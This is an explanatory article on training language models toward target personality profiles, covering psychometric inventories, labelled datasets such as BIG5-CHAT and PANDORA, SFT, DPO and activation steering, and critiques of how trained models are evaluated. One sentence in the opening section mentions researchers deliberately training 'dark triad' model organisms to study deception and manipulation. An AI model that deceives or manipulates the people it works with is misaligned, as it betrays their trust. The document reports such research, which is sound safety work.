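# Fine-tuning language models toward target personality profiles

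## What is a personality profile, and how is a model trained toward one?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers can train a finished model further, which is called fine-tuning. One use of fine-tuning is to give a model a personality, so that it writes like someone outgoing or reserved, careful or careless, kind or hostile. Researchers describe the personality they want in terms borrowed from psychology. They choose traits and a level for each, or a personality type if the system uses types, and this choice is the target profile. They then train the model until its text, or its answers to a personality test, match the profile.

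*BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 100,000 exchanges with replies written to show a high or low level of a personality trait. In one example, Sharif has just helped a friend, Karis, out of a tough spot and writes to ask how Karis is feeling. With agreeableness set high, Karis thanks Sharif effusively and calls Sharif an amazing friend. With agreeableness set low, Karis answers, "I don't need your sympathy or your help," and adds that Sharif is only trying to get on Karis's good side. To generate the replies, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a model on Facebook posts by writers with known personality scores, set it to high or low, and used it to shift the word choices of a larger chat model. The replies then served as training data for other models.

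People train models toward personality profiles for different reasons. Builders of conversational agents want to adapt an agent to its users and setting, the motive Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) give in *FATE-5*. Li and colleagues add educational tools and mental health platforms, where manner matters as much as content. Social scientists want simulated populations. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe "silicon samples", pools of artificial respondents that each answer in line with a description of age, education or personality. They recommend using these to generate hypotheses, not to replace studies of real people. Safety researchers sometimes train a model toward bad traits deliberately, as Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) do in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* to create a controlled example of deception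 and manipulation that they can study.

### The Big Five, the MBTI and the dark triad

The Big Five is based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most in daily life. Psychologists collected adjectives, had people rate themselves or others on them, and ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Raters who call someone talkative, for example, tend to call the same person energetic, so the two words count toward one factor. They found five broad factors. The adjectives below are among those that Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) adapted from this research in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* to mark the two ends of each trait.

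| Trait | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | uncreative, uninquisitive | creative, curious |
| Conscientiousness | irresponsible, lazy | responsible, hardworking |
| Extraversion | silent, unenergetic | talkative, energetic |
| Agreeableness | uncooperative, unaltruistic | cooperative, altruistic |
| Neuroticism | easygoing, emotionally stable | anxious, emotionally unstable |

All five traits are continuous, so a target profile can be a list of numbers. Cho and colleagues use five scores from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues set one trait at a time to either "high" or "low".

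Isabel Briggs Myers and her mother, Katharine Briggs, based the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, and wrote questions to sort people into the categories it suggested. The test measures four either/or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. These combine into 16 types, such as INTJ for introversion, intuition, thinking and judging. The preference for thinking or feeling matters most for later experiments. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes thinking as an emphasis on logic and consistency, and feeling as an emphasis on personal values and other people. Because the preferences are either/or, two people who score just on opposite sides of a cut-off get opposite letters, and one person can change type by retaking the test. Li and colleagues give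 this poor agreement between first and second sittings as one of their reasons for preferring the Big Five.

The dark triad is much narrower than the Big Five and doesn't cover traits such as curiosity or tidiness. In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped three antisocial traits under one name: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation and flexible morals), narcissism (grandiosity and a touchy ego) and psychopathy (emotional coldness toward others). Researchers already had separate scales for each trait, some of them decades old. All three traits are subclinical, meaning they describe ordinary people and are not diagnoses. Lulla and colleagues note that the three traits share a core of low agreeableness, so the dark triad partly overlaps with the Big Five.

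### From answers to a score

Psychologists measure all of these with inventories, standard questionnaires that come with a published scoring key. Each item is a brief statement, such as "is talkative", that the respondent rates, usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items. The IPIP-NEO has 300, or 120 in its shorter version, and also covers 30 narrower facets of the five traits. The Short Dark Triad has 27, nine for each trait.

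The trait score is the average of the ratings, after reversing items where agreement is a sign of a low level of the trait. For example, agreement with "tends to be quiet" is a sign of low extraversion, so the scoring key subtracts that answer from 6. If a model answers 4 to "is talkative", 5 to "is full of energy" and 2 to "tends to be quiet", the 2 counts as 4, and the extraversion score is (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.33.

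Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. A model that answered 5 to all three statements would contradict itself, and its score would drop to (5 + 5 + 1) / 3, or 3.67. This check works imperfectly with models, because the survey of psychological measurement with language models lists inconsistent handling of reversed items among their known weaknesses.

### Ways to move a model toward a profile

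Every language model begins with pretraining, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, point out that this writing contains traces of the personalities of the many people who produced it. Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions, which also affects its manner. A model therefore already has personality tendencies before anyone trains it toward a chosen profile. When Li and colleagues gave the BFI to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with no mention of personality, it scored 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness and 2.1 on neuroticism.

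Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues to train the model to predict text, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For a target of high conscientiousness, each example pairs a message with a conscientious reply, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply. The examples don't include replies the model should avoid.

Preference optimization adds the missing counterexample by training on two replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. Older versions first train a separate model to score replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and trains directly on the pairs, widening the gap in probability between the two replies relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Personality data suit this method unusually well because the opposite trait level already provides the rejected reply. In the example above, a model trained toward agreeableness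 would learn to prefer Karis's thanks and avoid Karis's rebuff. Liu and colleagues used the same 12,159 pairs twice, first to train one model to prefer the thinking reply and then, with the labels swapped, to train another to prefer the feeling reply.

SFT and DPO define what the model should learn, and developers can run either one with a LoRA adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them. A single weight table in a mid-sized model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096. Together they have 262,144 numbers to train, under 2 percent of the original. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained this way. The method takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights, and developers can keep the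 adapter as a separate file or merge it permanently into the model.

Researchers can also move a model toward a profile without changing its weights. A personality prompt is an instruction given at the time of use, and can be as simple as "You are a person with high extraversion." Activation steering changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in the activations that goes with a trait, typically by comparing the activations for text that shows the trait with those for text that does not. They then add some amount of that direction while the model is writing. For comparison with their own method, Cho and colleagues added one direction per trait in the middle layers and scaled each by the target profile.

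### What "the model has the trait" can mean

When researchers announce that their model is now highly extraverted, they may have any of three measurements in mind.

The most common measure of a model's personality is the self-report score, which researchers compute from the model's own answers to a personality inventory. It takes little effort and allows comparison across studies. The term "self-report" comes from human psychology and should not be taken too literally. *Personality testing of large language models* leaves open whether such answers reflect anything like self-reflection, only language processing, or chance.

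Trait expression is what others perceive in the model's writing. Cho and colleagues had two agents with different target profiles talk for ten turns about a topic such as making friends, then asked human raters and judge models which agent showed more of a given trait. Li and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise high and low trait levels.

A behavioral measure is based on a model's choices in a task that does not mention personality. Liu and colleagues had models choose between lotteries and accept or decline travel proposals. In another task, the model picks between two machines that pay out rewards, after seeing one result from machine A and three from machine B. Whether it picks A, the less familiar machine, reveals something about its attitude to uncertainty.

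These measurements can disagree. In St John's College's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can report being very agreeable on a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 300 items to 25 models and found that stable self-reports did not predict what the models did. A study that measured only questionnaire answers therefore supports claims only about those answers. Some psychologists would not use the word "personality" here. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* attributes only personality expression to models, meaning statistical regularities in what they write. Researchers also dispute whether inventories made for people suit models, a question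 Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) take up in *Personality Without Persons?*.

### When a model's score can be trusted

The most thorough check of self-report scores is by Serapio-García and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Psychologists judge a test by how scores vary across many people, but a model is a single respondent, so the researchers created variation by changing the prompt. They presented each item with one of 50 short self-descriptions (one mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter), one of five lead-in phrases and one of five wordings of the answer scale. Each of the 1,250 resulting combinations served as one respondent. The IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 related tests had 419 items in total, so each of the 18 models gave 523,750 answers.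 The models saw each item separately so that no answer could influence the next.

The analysis began with reliability: do the items for one trait agree with each other? A standard gauge is Cronbach's alpha,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − S / V),

where k is the number of items, S is the sum of the variances of the single items and V is the variance of the total score. If the items vary independently, V equals S and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, V grows much larger than S and alpha approaches 1. Serapio-García and colleagues called 0.9 or more excellent and anything below 0.5 unacceptable. PaLM 62B, a Google model with pretraining only, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model after training to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s on all the reliability measures.

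Items can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also tested validity. Extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with extraversion scores on the BFI, and much less with BFI agreeableness. They should also correlate with positive mood on another questionnaire, as they do in people. The average correlation between matching scales on the two inventories was about zero for the Llama 2 models with pretraining only, 0.59 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. Self-report scores therefore carried information for large models that had learned to follow instructions, and little or none for models with pretraining only. Small chat models fell in between, which matters because much of the research on personality training uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights). Newer small models may well answer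 more consistently than those of 2023, but researchers who rely on their scores should check this.

Once the same researchers had scores they trusted, they tried to change them through prompts alone. They combined 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to define nine levels of each trait. In eleven of the twelve models they tested, scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied widely. Out of a possible 4 points, the typical score rose between the lowest and highest levels by 3.67 in Flan-PaLM 540B and by 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smallest models. Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model.

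They also had the largest model of each family write social media posts under the same prompts, and scored the posts with a separate text-analysis tool. Questionnaire scores and post ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, against 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the same prompt shaped both the answers and the posts, and the prompts deliberately ran from one extreme of each trait to the other, which raises any correlation. In the terms used above, the result links self-report to trait expression rather than to behavior, because the posts were written in character.

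### The named-target test

Because a sentence in the prompt can move a score by more than three points, tests of trained models need to account for the prompt. Li and colleagues began each training example with an instruction that named the trait and its level, and they kept that instruction when they gave the trained models the questionnaires. This is a named-target test, meaning that the prompt states the personality the model was trained toward. Such a test cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. When the target was high, Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 5.0 out of 5 on the BFI with a personality prompt and no training, so adding training could not raise the average, which was again 5.0.

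Testing the trained model with the instruction in place is right for some purposes, such as when a developer plans to release the model with that instruction permanently included and needs to know how the two perform together. But the test gives no evidence about what the training changed in the weights, or about how the model would answer if nobody named the trait.

Liu and colleagues separate the effects of training and prompting. They compare the original model with the trained model when neither has a personality prompt, so any difference is due to training. They also give both models the same prompt to see whether training still adds something, and give trained models a prompt for the opposite preference to see which has the stronger effect. Their questionnaire has 46 items on thinking and feeling. With no personality prompt, Llama 3.1 8B chose the feeling answer on 20 of them (43.5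 percent) before training and 27 (58.7 percent) after training toward feeling.

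## Can models learn a profile from the writing of people who took personality tests?

The most direct source of training text for a target profile is writing by people who have taken a personality test. A model can learn from how high and low scorers write instead of from someone's idea of how a conscientious person sounds. Researchers have used four main collections of this kind, and some of their personality labels are more trustworthy than others.

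### Four collections of labelled writing

The oldest of these datasets is a set of student essays that the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King published in 1999. The students wrote about their thoughts and experiences and filled in a standard personality questionnaire. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,467 essays, averaging about 770 words. The dataset labels each student only as high or low on each trait, with roughly half the students in each group. A student just above the dividing line for extraversion therefore has the same label as the most outgoing student in the sample.

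Facebook supplied far more text. Between 2008 and 2012, over 7 million users took a quiz called myPersonality, and over 3 million of them agreed to let researchers see their profiles and scores, according to *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018). Researchers can no longer obtain this dataset. *Exploring the Interplay between Musical Preferences and Personality* (2025) notes that collecting it through a Facebook app was controversial.

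BIG5-CHAT draws on a separate collection of 846,304 Facebook posts by writers with a median age of 22. The source of their Big Five scores is unclear. Li and colleagues credit the data to *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper describes 500,000 tweets and 681,288 blog posts, with trait scores that a program estimated from the words of each message. If the Facebook scores were estimated the same way, a model trained on them learns the word patterns the program uses to score extraversion, which may differ from how extraverts write. There is some evidence that they were, because a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on the posts recovered the high or low labels of unseen posts 93.8 percent of the time, which is far more accurate than predictions of questionnaire scores from social media text.

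PANDORA, described in *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020), is a collection of 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users of the discussion site Reddit. The researchers searched for users who had posted their own test results instead of testing anyone themselves. They found 9,084 who gave an MBTI type in the short self-descriptions that Reddit shows beside usernames, and 1,608 who had posted Big Five scores in comments. The Big Five scores came from a dozen tests with different scales, so the researchers converted them to percentiles. People who post their test results are unusual. The average score in PANDORA is at about the 37th percentile for extraversion and the 62nd for openness. Of the users with an MBTI type, 79 percent are introverts and 89 percent prefer intuition to sensing.

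A popular set of MBTI posts on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, has a similar skew. It has up to 50 posts from each of about 8,700 members of an online personality forum, and more than three quarters of these members are introverts. Gjurković and colleagues list it among the smaller datasets that researchers turned to after losing access to myPersonality, and others have since used it to train language models toward MBTI types. The forum members declared their own types, and nobody checked them. Because they came to the forum to discuss personality, many posts mention types by name, so a model may learn to talk about being an INFP without learning to write like one.

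The datasets also differ in whether the writers consented. Users of myPersonality chose to donate their data. Gjurković and colleagues did not ask Reddit users individually, relying instead on an ethics code that permits archival research without consent when disclosure would not put people at risk. They remove content on request. By contrast, for *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting*, researchers recruited 1,105 Reddit users who took a Big Five questionnaire and agreed to have their Reddit activity collected. The student essays raise privacy problems too. When Rajput and colleagues used them to fine-tune a model through OpenAI, the company's moderation rules on personal data screened out about 300 essays.

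### Why the signal is weak

Traits affect word choice. Li and colleagues cite research on bloggers in which conscientious people used words such as "completed" more often and swore less, while extraverts wrote more about friends and drinking. But these differences are small. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's traits from their Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with the people's questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average. A model trained on the 1,105 Reddit volunteers reached 0.33. The best predictions for PANDORA ranged from 0.27 for openness to 0.39 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.3 means predictions from the text account for about 9 percent of the variation in scores.

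Topic and platform affect word choice more than personality does. Vu and colleagues found that disagreeable language was coarse on Twitter and fairly polite on blogs. Conscientious tweets often mentioned the gym, but conscientious blog posts did not.

Each person's label also applies to everything they wrote, whether or not it shows the trait. PANDORA averages about 1,800 comments per user, and an extravert's label covers all of them, including any about a faulty power supply. Most words depend on the subject and the grammar, so the label does little to help a model predict them. Even a model that learned the data perfectly would reproduce only the small difference between how real extraverts and introverts write.

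Vu and colleagues got a much stronger effect by using extreme trait scores. They trained a small add-on that takes trait scores as numbers, then set one trait to three standard deviations above or below average, further out than almost any real person. Two psychologists read groups of five short texts and sorted the groups into low, neutral and high with 87.3 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A model can clearly learn a trait from labelled text when the labels closely match the words, as they did here because a program had derived the labels from the words.

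### An early attempt with GPT-2

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, were among the first to train a language model on text selected by trait. Their data came from a 2019 competition and contained written answers to questions about how to handle particular situations, with each answer labeled with Big Five scores. For each trait, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the answers that scored above 4 out of 5. GPT-2 could not reliably answer on a rating scale, so they had it continue statements from a 50-item questionnaire and used a classifier to score the continuations. They scored emotional stability instead of neuroticism, its reverse, so that high scores were desirable on every trait.

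| Training text selected for | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.08 | Openness, +0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.08 | Openness, +0.40 |
| Extraversion | +0.32 | Openness, +0.34 |
| Emotional stability | +0.08 | Agreeableness, −0.32 |
| Openness | +0.50 | Extraversion, +0.56 |

In all five cases, another trait changed more than the target trait, and training on agreeable answers made the model slightly less agreeable. Openness rose by at least 0.30 whichever trait the researchers had selected for. The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 learned the general style of the competition answers, which all five training sets shared. Karra and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not give precise control.

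### Five newer models and the student essays

Rajput and colleagues repeated the attempt with newer models and all five traits at once. They trained Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 on the student essays. Each example asked for an essay by a person "positive" or "negative" in each of the five traits, and the reply was a real essay by a student with those labels. For preference training, they paired each essay with three others by students whose labels differed in at least one trait. They used these pairs for DPO and for ORPO, a similar method that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. They trained GPT-3.5 with SFT only.

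They then gave every model the IPIP-NEO, testing it on all 32 possible combinations of high and low levels of the five traits. A trait counted as high if its average score was above 3 and low if it was below 3. This was a named-target test, because each item came with an instruction telling the model to answer as if it were positive or negative in each trait.

The first finding was that answers varied less after training. In the four models with reported figures, the variance on a scale of 1 to 5 ranged from 1.52 to 1.91 before SFT on the essays and from 1.23 to 1.46 afterward. For GPT-3.5, three answer formats gave variances of 1.80, 1.52 and 1.81 before training and 1.23, 1.24 and 1.30 after. Rajput and colleagues conclude that training makes questionnaire results more reliable. The closer agreement between formats supports this, but the drop in variance could also come from answers drifting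 toward the middle of the scale. The figures cover all 32 target profiles, and a model that played those profiles well would answer very differently from one to the next.

The second finding concerns full-profile accuracy, the share of cases in which all five traits match their intended levels. Guessing would match 1 profile in 32, or 3.1 percent. The table adds up the results across models.

| Training | Models | Matches after training on essays | Matches after adding questionnaire items | Expected from guessing |
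|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 of 160 | 7 of 160 | 5 of 160 |
| SFT | 5 | 7 of 160 | 8 of 160 | 5 of 160 |
| DPO | 4 | 3 of 128 | 4 of 128 | 4 of 128 |
| ORPO | 4 | 5 of 128 | 4 of 128 | 4 of 128 |

The best result was 3 of 32 profiles matched, by Gemma 7B with no training. A model that flipped a coin for each trait would match 3 or more profiles about 8 percent of the time, so across 18 combinations of model and training method, at least one score that high is more likely than not. A model that gave the same answers whatever the instruction would match exactly one profile, as 11 of the 18 combinations did. Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between methods are not meaningful.

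Adding questionnaire items to the training prompts made no clear difference. The researchers added about half of the items, with answers that fitted each profile, and kept the rest for the test. The models were still trained to reply with the essay, so they mostly practised writing an essay to go with a set of answers rather than giving the answers.

Another possible explanation was that safety training might stop a model from expressing an unpleasant personality. Rajput and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three of the models, which other developers had altered to refuse less. These did about as well as the originals. The best, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, also reached 3 of 32.

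### Why one trait at a time looks better

Rajput and colleagues say that their models did about as well on single traits as models in earlier studies. Single-trait results can look respectable while full-profile accuracy stays very low, because a model must get all five traits right to match a profile. If it gets each trait right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, it matches the full profile 0.6⁵ of the time, or 7.8 percent. At 80 percent per trait, it matches 33 percent of profiles, and at 90 percent, 59 percent. Full-profile accuracy is even lower if the errors always fall on the same trait. A model that always got neuroticism wrong and the other four traits right would average 80 percent per trait but match no profiles.

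In one of the paper's examples, a student wrote, "I went to Sixth Street last night and had a blast," in an essay that was mostly about living at home under strict parents. The trained GPT-3.5 classified the student as an extravert, although the questionnaire had put the student on the introverted side. It classified the other four traits correctly.

Full-profile accuracy is a strict measure, since four correct traits count the same as none. But anyone who wants a calm, careful and agreeable assistant needs those traits together, and they cannot tell from an average over single traits whether a model combines them. Studies should ideally report both measures.

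### Faint cues, weak training or a poor test?

Rajput and colleagues blame the essays, arguing that people writing freely don't give enough clues to their personality. Li and colleagues have evidence for this, since a classifier they trained on the same essays got only 50 to 60 percent of the labels right, close to guessing. However, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial language models score people's spontaneous streams of thought, and the scores agreed to some extent with the people's own questionnaire results. Free writing probably does contain clues to personality, but they are faint, and a small model may need far more than 2,000 essays to pick them up.

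The training was also light. The code that Rajput and colleagues released runs SFT on the open models for three passes over 1,652 essays in batches of eight, or about 620 updates to the weights. It raises the learning rate gradually over the first 500 updates, leaving only about 120 at the full rate. The paper's main text gives a much shorter warm-up of 10 percent. Training did change the variance of the answers, but a longer run might have had more effect.

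Neither explanation accounts for the results of the untrained models, which matched only 7 of 160 profiles even though their prompts named all five target traits. In Li and colleagues' tests, an untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 4.5 on the IPIP-NEO when prompted for a high level of one trait and 2.1 when prompted for a low level, both well clear of the midpoint. Serapio-García and colleagues found that setting five traits at once is harder, but a near-total failure to follow the instruction suggests that the models were too weak for this test or that the test was unsuitable. For instance, "positive in neuroticism" is an odd phrase, and 6 to 10 percent of the answers were unusable. Because the models responded so little to a direct instruction, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of training.

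It also measured only self-report, although the models had learned to write essays. Rajput and colleagues did not ask human readers to judge personality in the trained models' essays, so they would have missed any gain in trait expression there. For future work, they recommend using writing in which people respond to specific situations that bring out their traits. Karra and colleagues' competition answers were writing of this kind, but GPT-2 still could not learn one trait from them without changing the others.

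## How is synthetic personality dialogue made?

Most human writing with personality labels, such as essays and Facebook posts, is not conversation, so a model trained on it gets little practice at replying to messages. Human-written collections also lack pairs of replies to the same message from people at opposite ends of a trait, which preference training needs. If an extravert writes about a party and an introvert writes about a broken computer, the texts differ in topic as well as personality, and a model may learn the topic. Many researchers therefore have language models write the dialogue.

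A simpler option is to reformat human text. *A Multi-Component AI Framework for Computational Psychology* (2025) turned the Reddit texts in PANDORA into instruction-response pairs. The instruction tells the model that it is a chatbot and lists the Reddit author's five traits as high, medium or low. The response is what that author wrote. This keeps the wording human and covers all five traits together, but the response doesn't answer a user's message, and there is no matching response from someone with the opposite traits.

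### How Li and colleagues built BIG5-CHAT

Li and colleagues wanted to take the personality from human writing and the conversational skill from a large model. For each trait, they ranked the Facebook posts in their dataset by score and labelled the top third high and the bottom third low.

They then trained five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, called expert generators, one for each trait. Each training example gave the trait, its level and the first five words of a post, and the model had to complete the post. One post begins "who's got time to eat?" and continues "I'll just have a can of frosting." The experts learned to write like Facebook users, which made them poor at conversation. When used on their own, they produced lines such as "rusted root at the lilac festival."

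Li and colleagues drew 10,000 scenarios at random from SODA, a collection of everyday social dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They kept each first speaker's message and generated a new reply for the second speaker, using the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the base model and one of the experts to steer it.

The steering happens at every word. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Before choosing the next word, a language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The base model and the expert both score the same vocabulary, so their scores can be added:

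combined score = base score + γ × expert score

The weight γ sets how strongly the expert influences the result, and Li and colleagues used 0.5. To convert scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose a reply begins "I'm still feeling pretty", and the base model gives "anxious" and "good" both a score of 2. Considering only these two words, each has a probability of 50 percent. An expert set to high neuroticism scores "anxious" at 3 and "good" at 1. The combined scores are 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 for "anxious" and 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for "good", which give probabilities of about 73 and 27 percent. Li and colleagues always took the highest-scoring word, which here is "anxious".

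The paper's text describes the added term as the difference between the expert's scores and the base model's, but the printed formula adds the expert's scores in full. Both versions give the same result in this example because the base model is undecided, but they differ when it has a preference. At a weight of 0.5, the printed formula gives the base model twice as much influence as the expert, while the version in the text would give them equal influence.

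The base model also writes the first five words without the expert. In the disagreeable reply to Sharif, those words are "Save it, Sharif. I don't", which is already hostile. The base model's prompt therefore probably named the trait too. If so, some of the personality in BIG5-CHAT comes from how Llama portrays a disagreeable person, not from the Facebook data.

Li and colleagues generated ten replies to each message, a high and a low version for each of the five traits. With 10,000 messages, this makes 100,000 replies, or 20,000 per trait. The two replies in a pair are meant to differ only in trait level, but for some traits they also differ in average length. Highly extraverted replies average 57 tokens, compared with 51 for introverted ones, and the gap for openness is almost as large. A model trained on these pairs can learn to write longer replies as well as to express the trait.

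### Checking the replies

Li and colleagues used their classifier to check the expert generators. They took 1,000 Facebook posts that were not in the generators' training data, kept the first five words of each, and had the generators complete them at a chosen trait level. The classifier's label matched the chosen level 80.4 percent of the time. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to complete the same posts, the match rate was 59.2 percent.

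The opening words of a real post may already suggest the opposite trait level, which makes the post hard to complete for a model that wasn't trained to do so. For a fairer comparison, reported in the appendix, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write whole posts on the same topics. The table shows how often the classifier agreed with the intended level, in percent.

| Trait | Experts completing posts | GPT-4o-mini completing posts | GPT-4o-mini writing whole posts |
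|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 80.0 | 59.5 | 78.0 |
| Extraversion | 80.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 |
| Agreeableness | 81.0 | 57.0 | 85.5 |
| Neuroticism | 78.5 | 59.5 | 84.0 |
| Average | 80.4 | 59.2 | 78.5 |

Most of the experts' 21-point lead disappears when GPT-4o-mini can choose its own opening. GPT-4o-mini then does better than the experts on agreeableness and neuroticism, and they keep a large lead only on openness.

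The classifier is also biased toward the experts because both were trained on the same collection of Facebook posts. If high scorers in that collection use certain slang, the experts learn to write it and the classifier learns to score it highly, even if it is unrelated to personality elsewhere. The test also used Facebook posts, so it gives no direct evidence about the 100,000 dialogue replies.

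The human evaluation does cover the replies. Two graduate students who knew the Big Five compared 200 replies from BIG5-CHAT with replies that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote from a simple personality prompt, without an expert. They did not know which system had written which reply. On average, they judged the BIG5-CHAT reply better at expressing the intended trait in 50.3 percent of cases, equal in 39.8 percent and worse in 10 percent. For realism, the figures were 47.8, 42.3 and 10 percent. The students agreed with each other moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 for expression and 0.55 for realism. (Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.)

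This is the best evidence that the expert generators improved the data, but it comes from only two raters, and Li and colleagues note that their evaluators were not psychologists. The students judged whether a reply showed the expected trait level, which favors replies that display the trait obviously. They did not compare the replies with what real extraverts or introverts would write to Sharif, so the evaluation can show that BIG5-CHAT improves on prompting but not that it resembles how people write.

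Other researchers now treat the labels as correct. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) uses BIG5-CHAT to test whether models can tell if a reply fits a personality. In the easier wrong answers, a reply is given the opposite label, such as an agreeable reply labelled disagreeable. In the harder ones, the label names a different trait, such as a highly extraverted reply labelled highly agreeable. But BIG5-CHAT controls only one trait in each reply. Karis's extraverted reply calls Sharif a lifesaver and proposes a drink to celebrate, which is also agreeable. A model that accepts the agreeable label for that reply would lose a point for a reasonable answer.

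### Machine Mindset and the self-awareness data

In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) built training data for all 16 MBTI types without using any writing by people with known personalities. They started with Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions for training chat models. For each instruction, ChatGPT picked the most suitable MBTI dimension and wrote two answers, one for each side of it. For example, an instruction about making a decision might get a thinking answer and a feeling answer. Cui and colleagues call these behavior datasets, although they contain written answers rather than choices in a task.

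ChatGPT assigned each instruction to only one of the four preferences, with the most going to sensing or intuition and very few to extraversion or introversion. Fine-tuning toward INFP therefore uses far fewer examples of introversion than of intuition. Cui and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a sign that extraversion has less influence. A simpler explanation is that Alpaca contains mostly requests for information and short pieces of writing, where sociability rarely matters.

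Cui and colleagues also had ChatGPT write what they call self-awareness datasets. These contain questions and answers in which the model describes its own personality as one of the 16 types. The researchers reasoned that people, especially children, often can't summarise their own personalities accurately, and that a model trained only to answer in a certain style might have the same difficulty.

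Cui and colleagues train each model in three steps. For INFP, they first run SFT on the behavior data for introversion, intuition, feeling and perceiving, then on the INFP self-awareness data. Finally, they use DPO to strengthen each preference. They train LoRA adapters for the SFT stages, so a user can turn an INFP model into an INTJ model by swapping the adapter. They made models for all 16 types in English and Chinese.

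The self-awareness data makes the later questionnaire results hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues gave their models an MBTI questionnaire, with some items reworded for clarity, after the self-awareness stage had trained each model to describe itself as its target type. A model that has learned to say it is introverted and enjoys time alone can answer an item about parties as an introvert would, even if the behavior data had no effect on it. This is close to inventory leakage, in which questionnaire items or paraphrases of them appear in a model's training data. The training questions can cause this problem without copying the items, because they teach the self-description needed to answer them.

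It would be better to give the model the questionnaire after the behavior stage and again after the self-awareness stage. A high score after the first stage would suggest that learning to answer in a certain style also changes how a model describes itself. Cui and colleagues warn that their results on the questionnaire are only a reference point, though mainly because it is multiple-choice. Other researchers can avoid the problem by using only the behavior data, and some have reused that data to study whether personality training changes a model's decisions.

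### Dialogues from Reddit journals

For *Beyond Discrete Personas*, Pal, Das and Srihari (2024) collected 18,817 diary entries by 1,372 users of two Reddit communities, aiming to create longer conversations based on real lives. They paired 906 of these users in every possible combination and had Llama 3 70B write a conversation for each pair, based on an entry by each user. This produced 418,476 dialogues of eight turns, and both people speak in each turn. The dialogues are less varied than their number suggests, because the average user appears in more than 900 of them.

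To select entries that reflect an author's personality, Pal and colleagues trained a Big Five classifier on PANDORA. One filter removes entries that differ too much from the author's average, and another removes authors who differ too much from the collection's average. The second filter makes the data more uniform but discards the people with the most distinctive personalities. Li and colleagues did the opposite when they labelled the top and bottom thirds of each trait.

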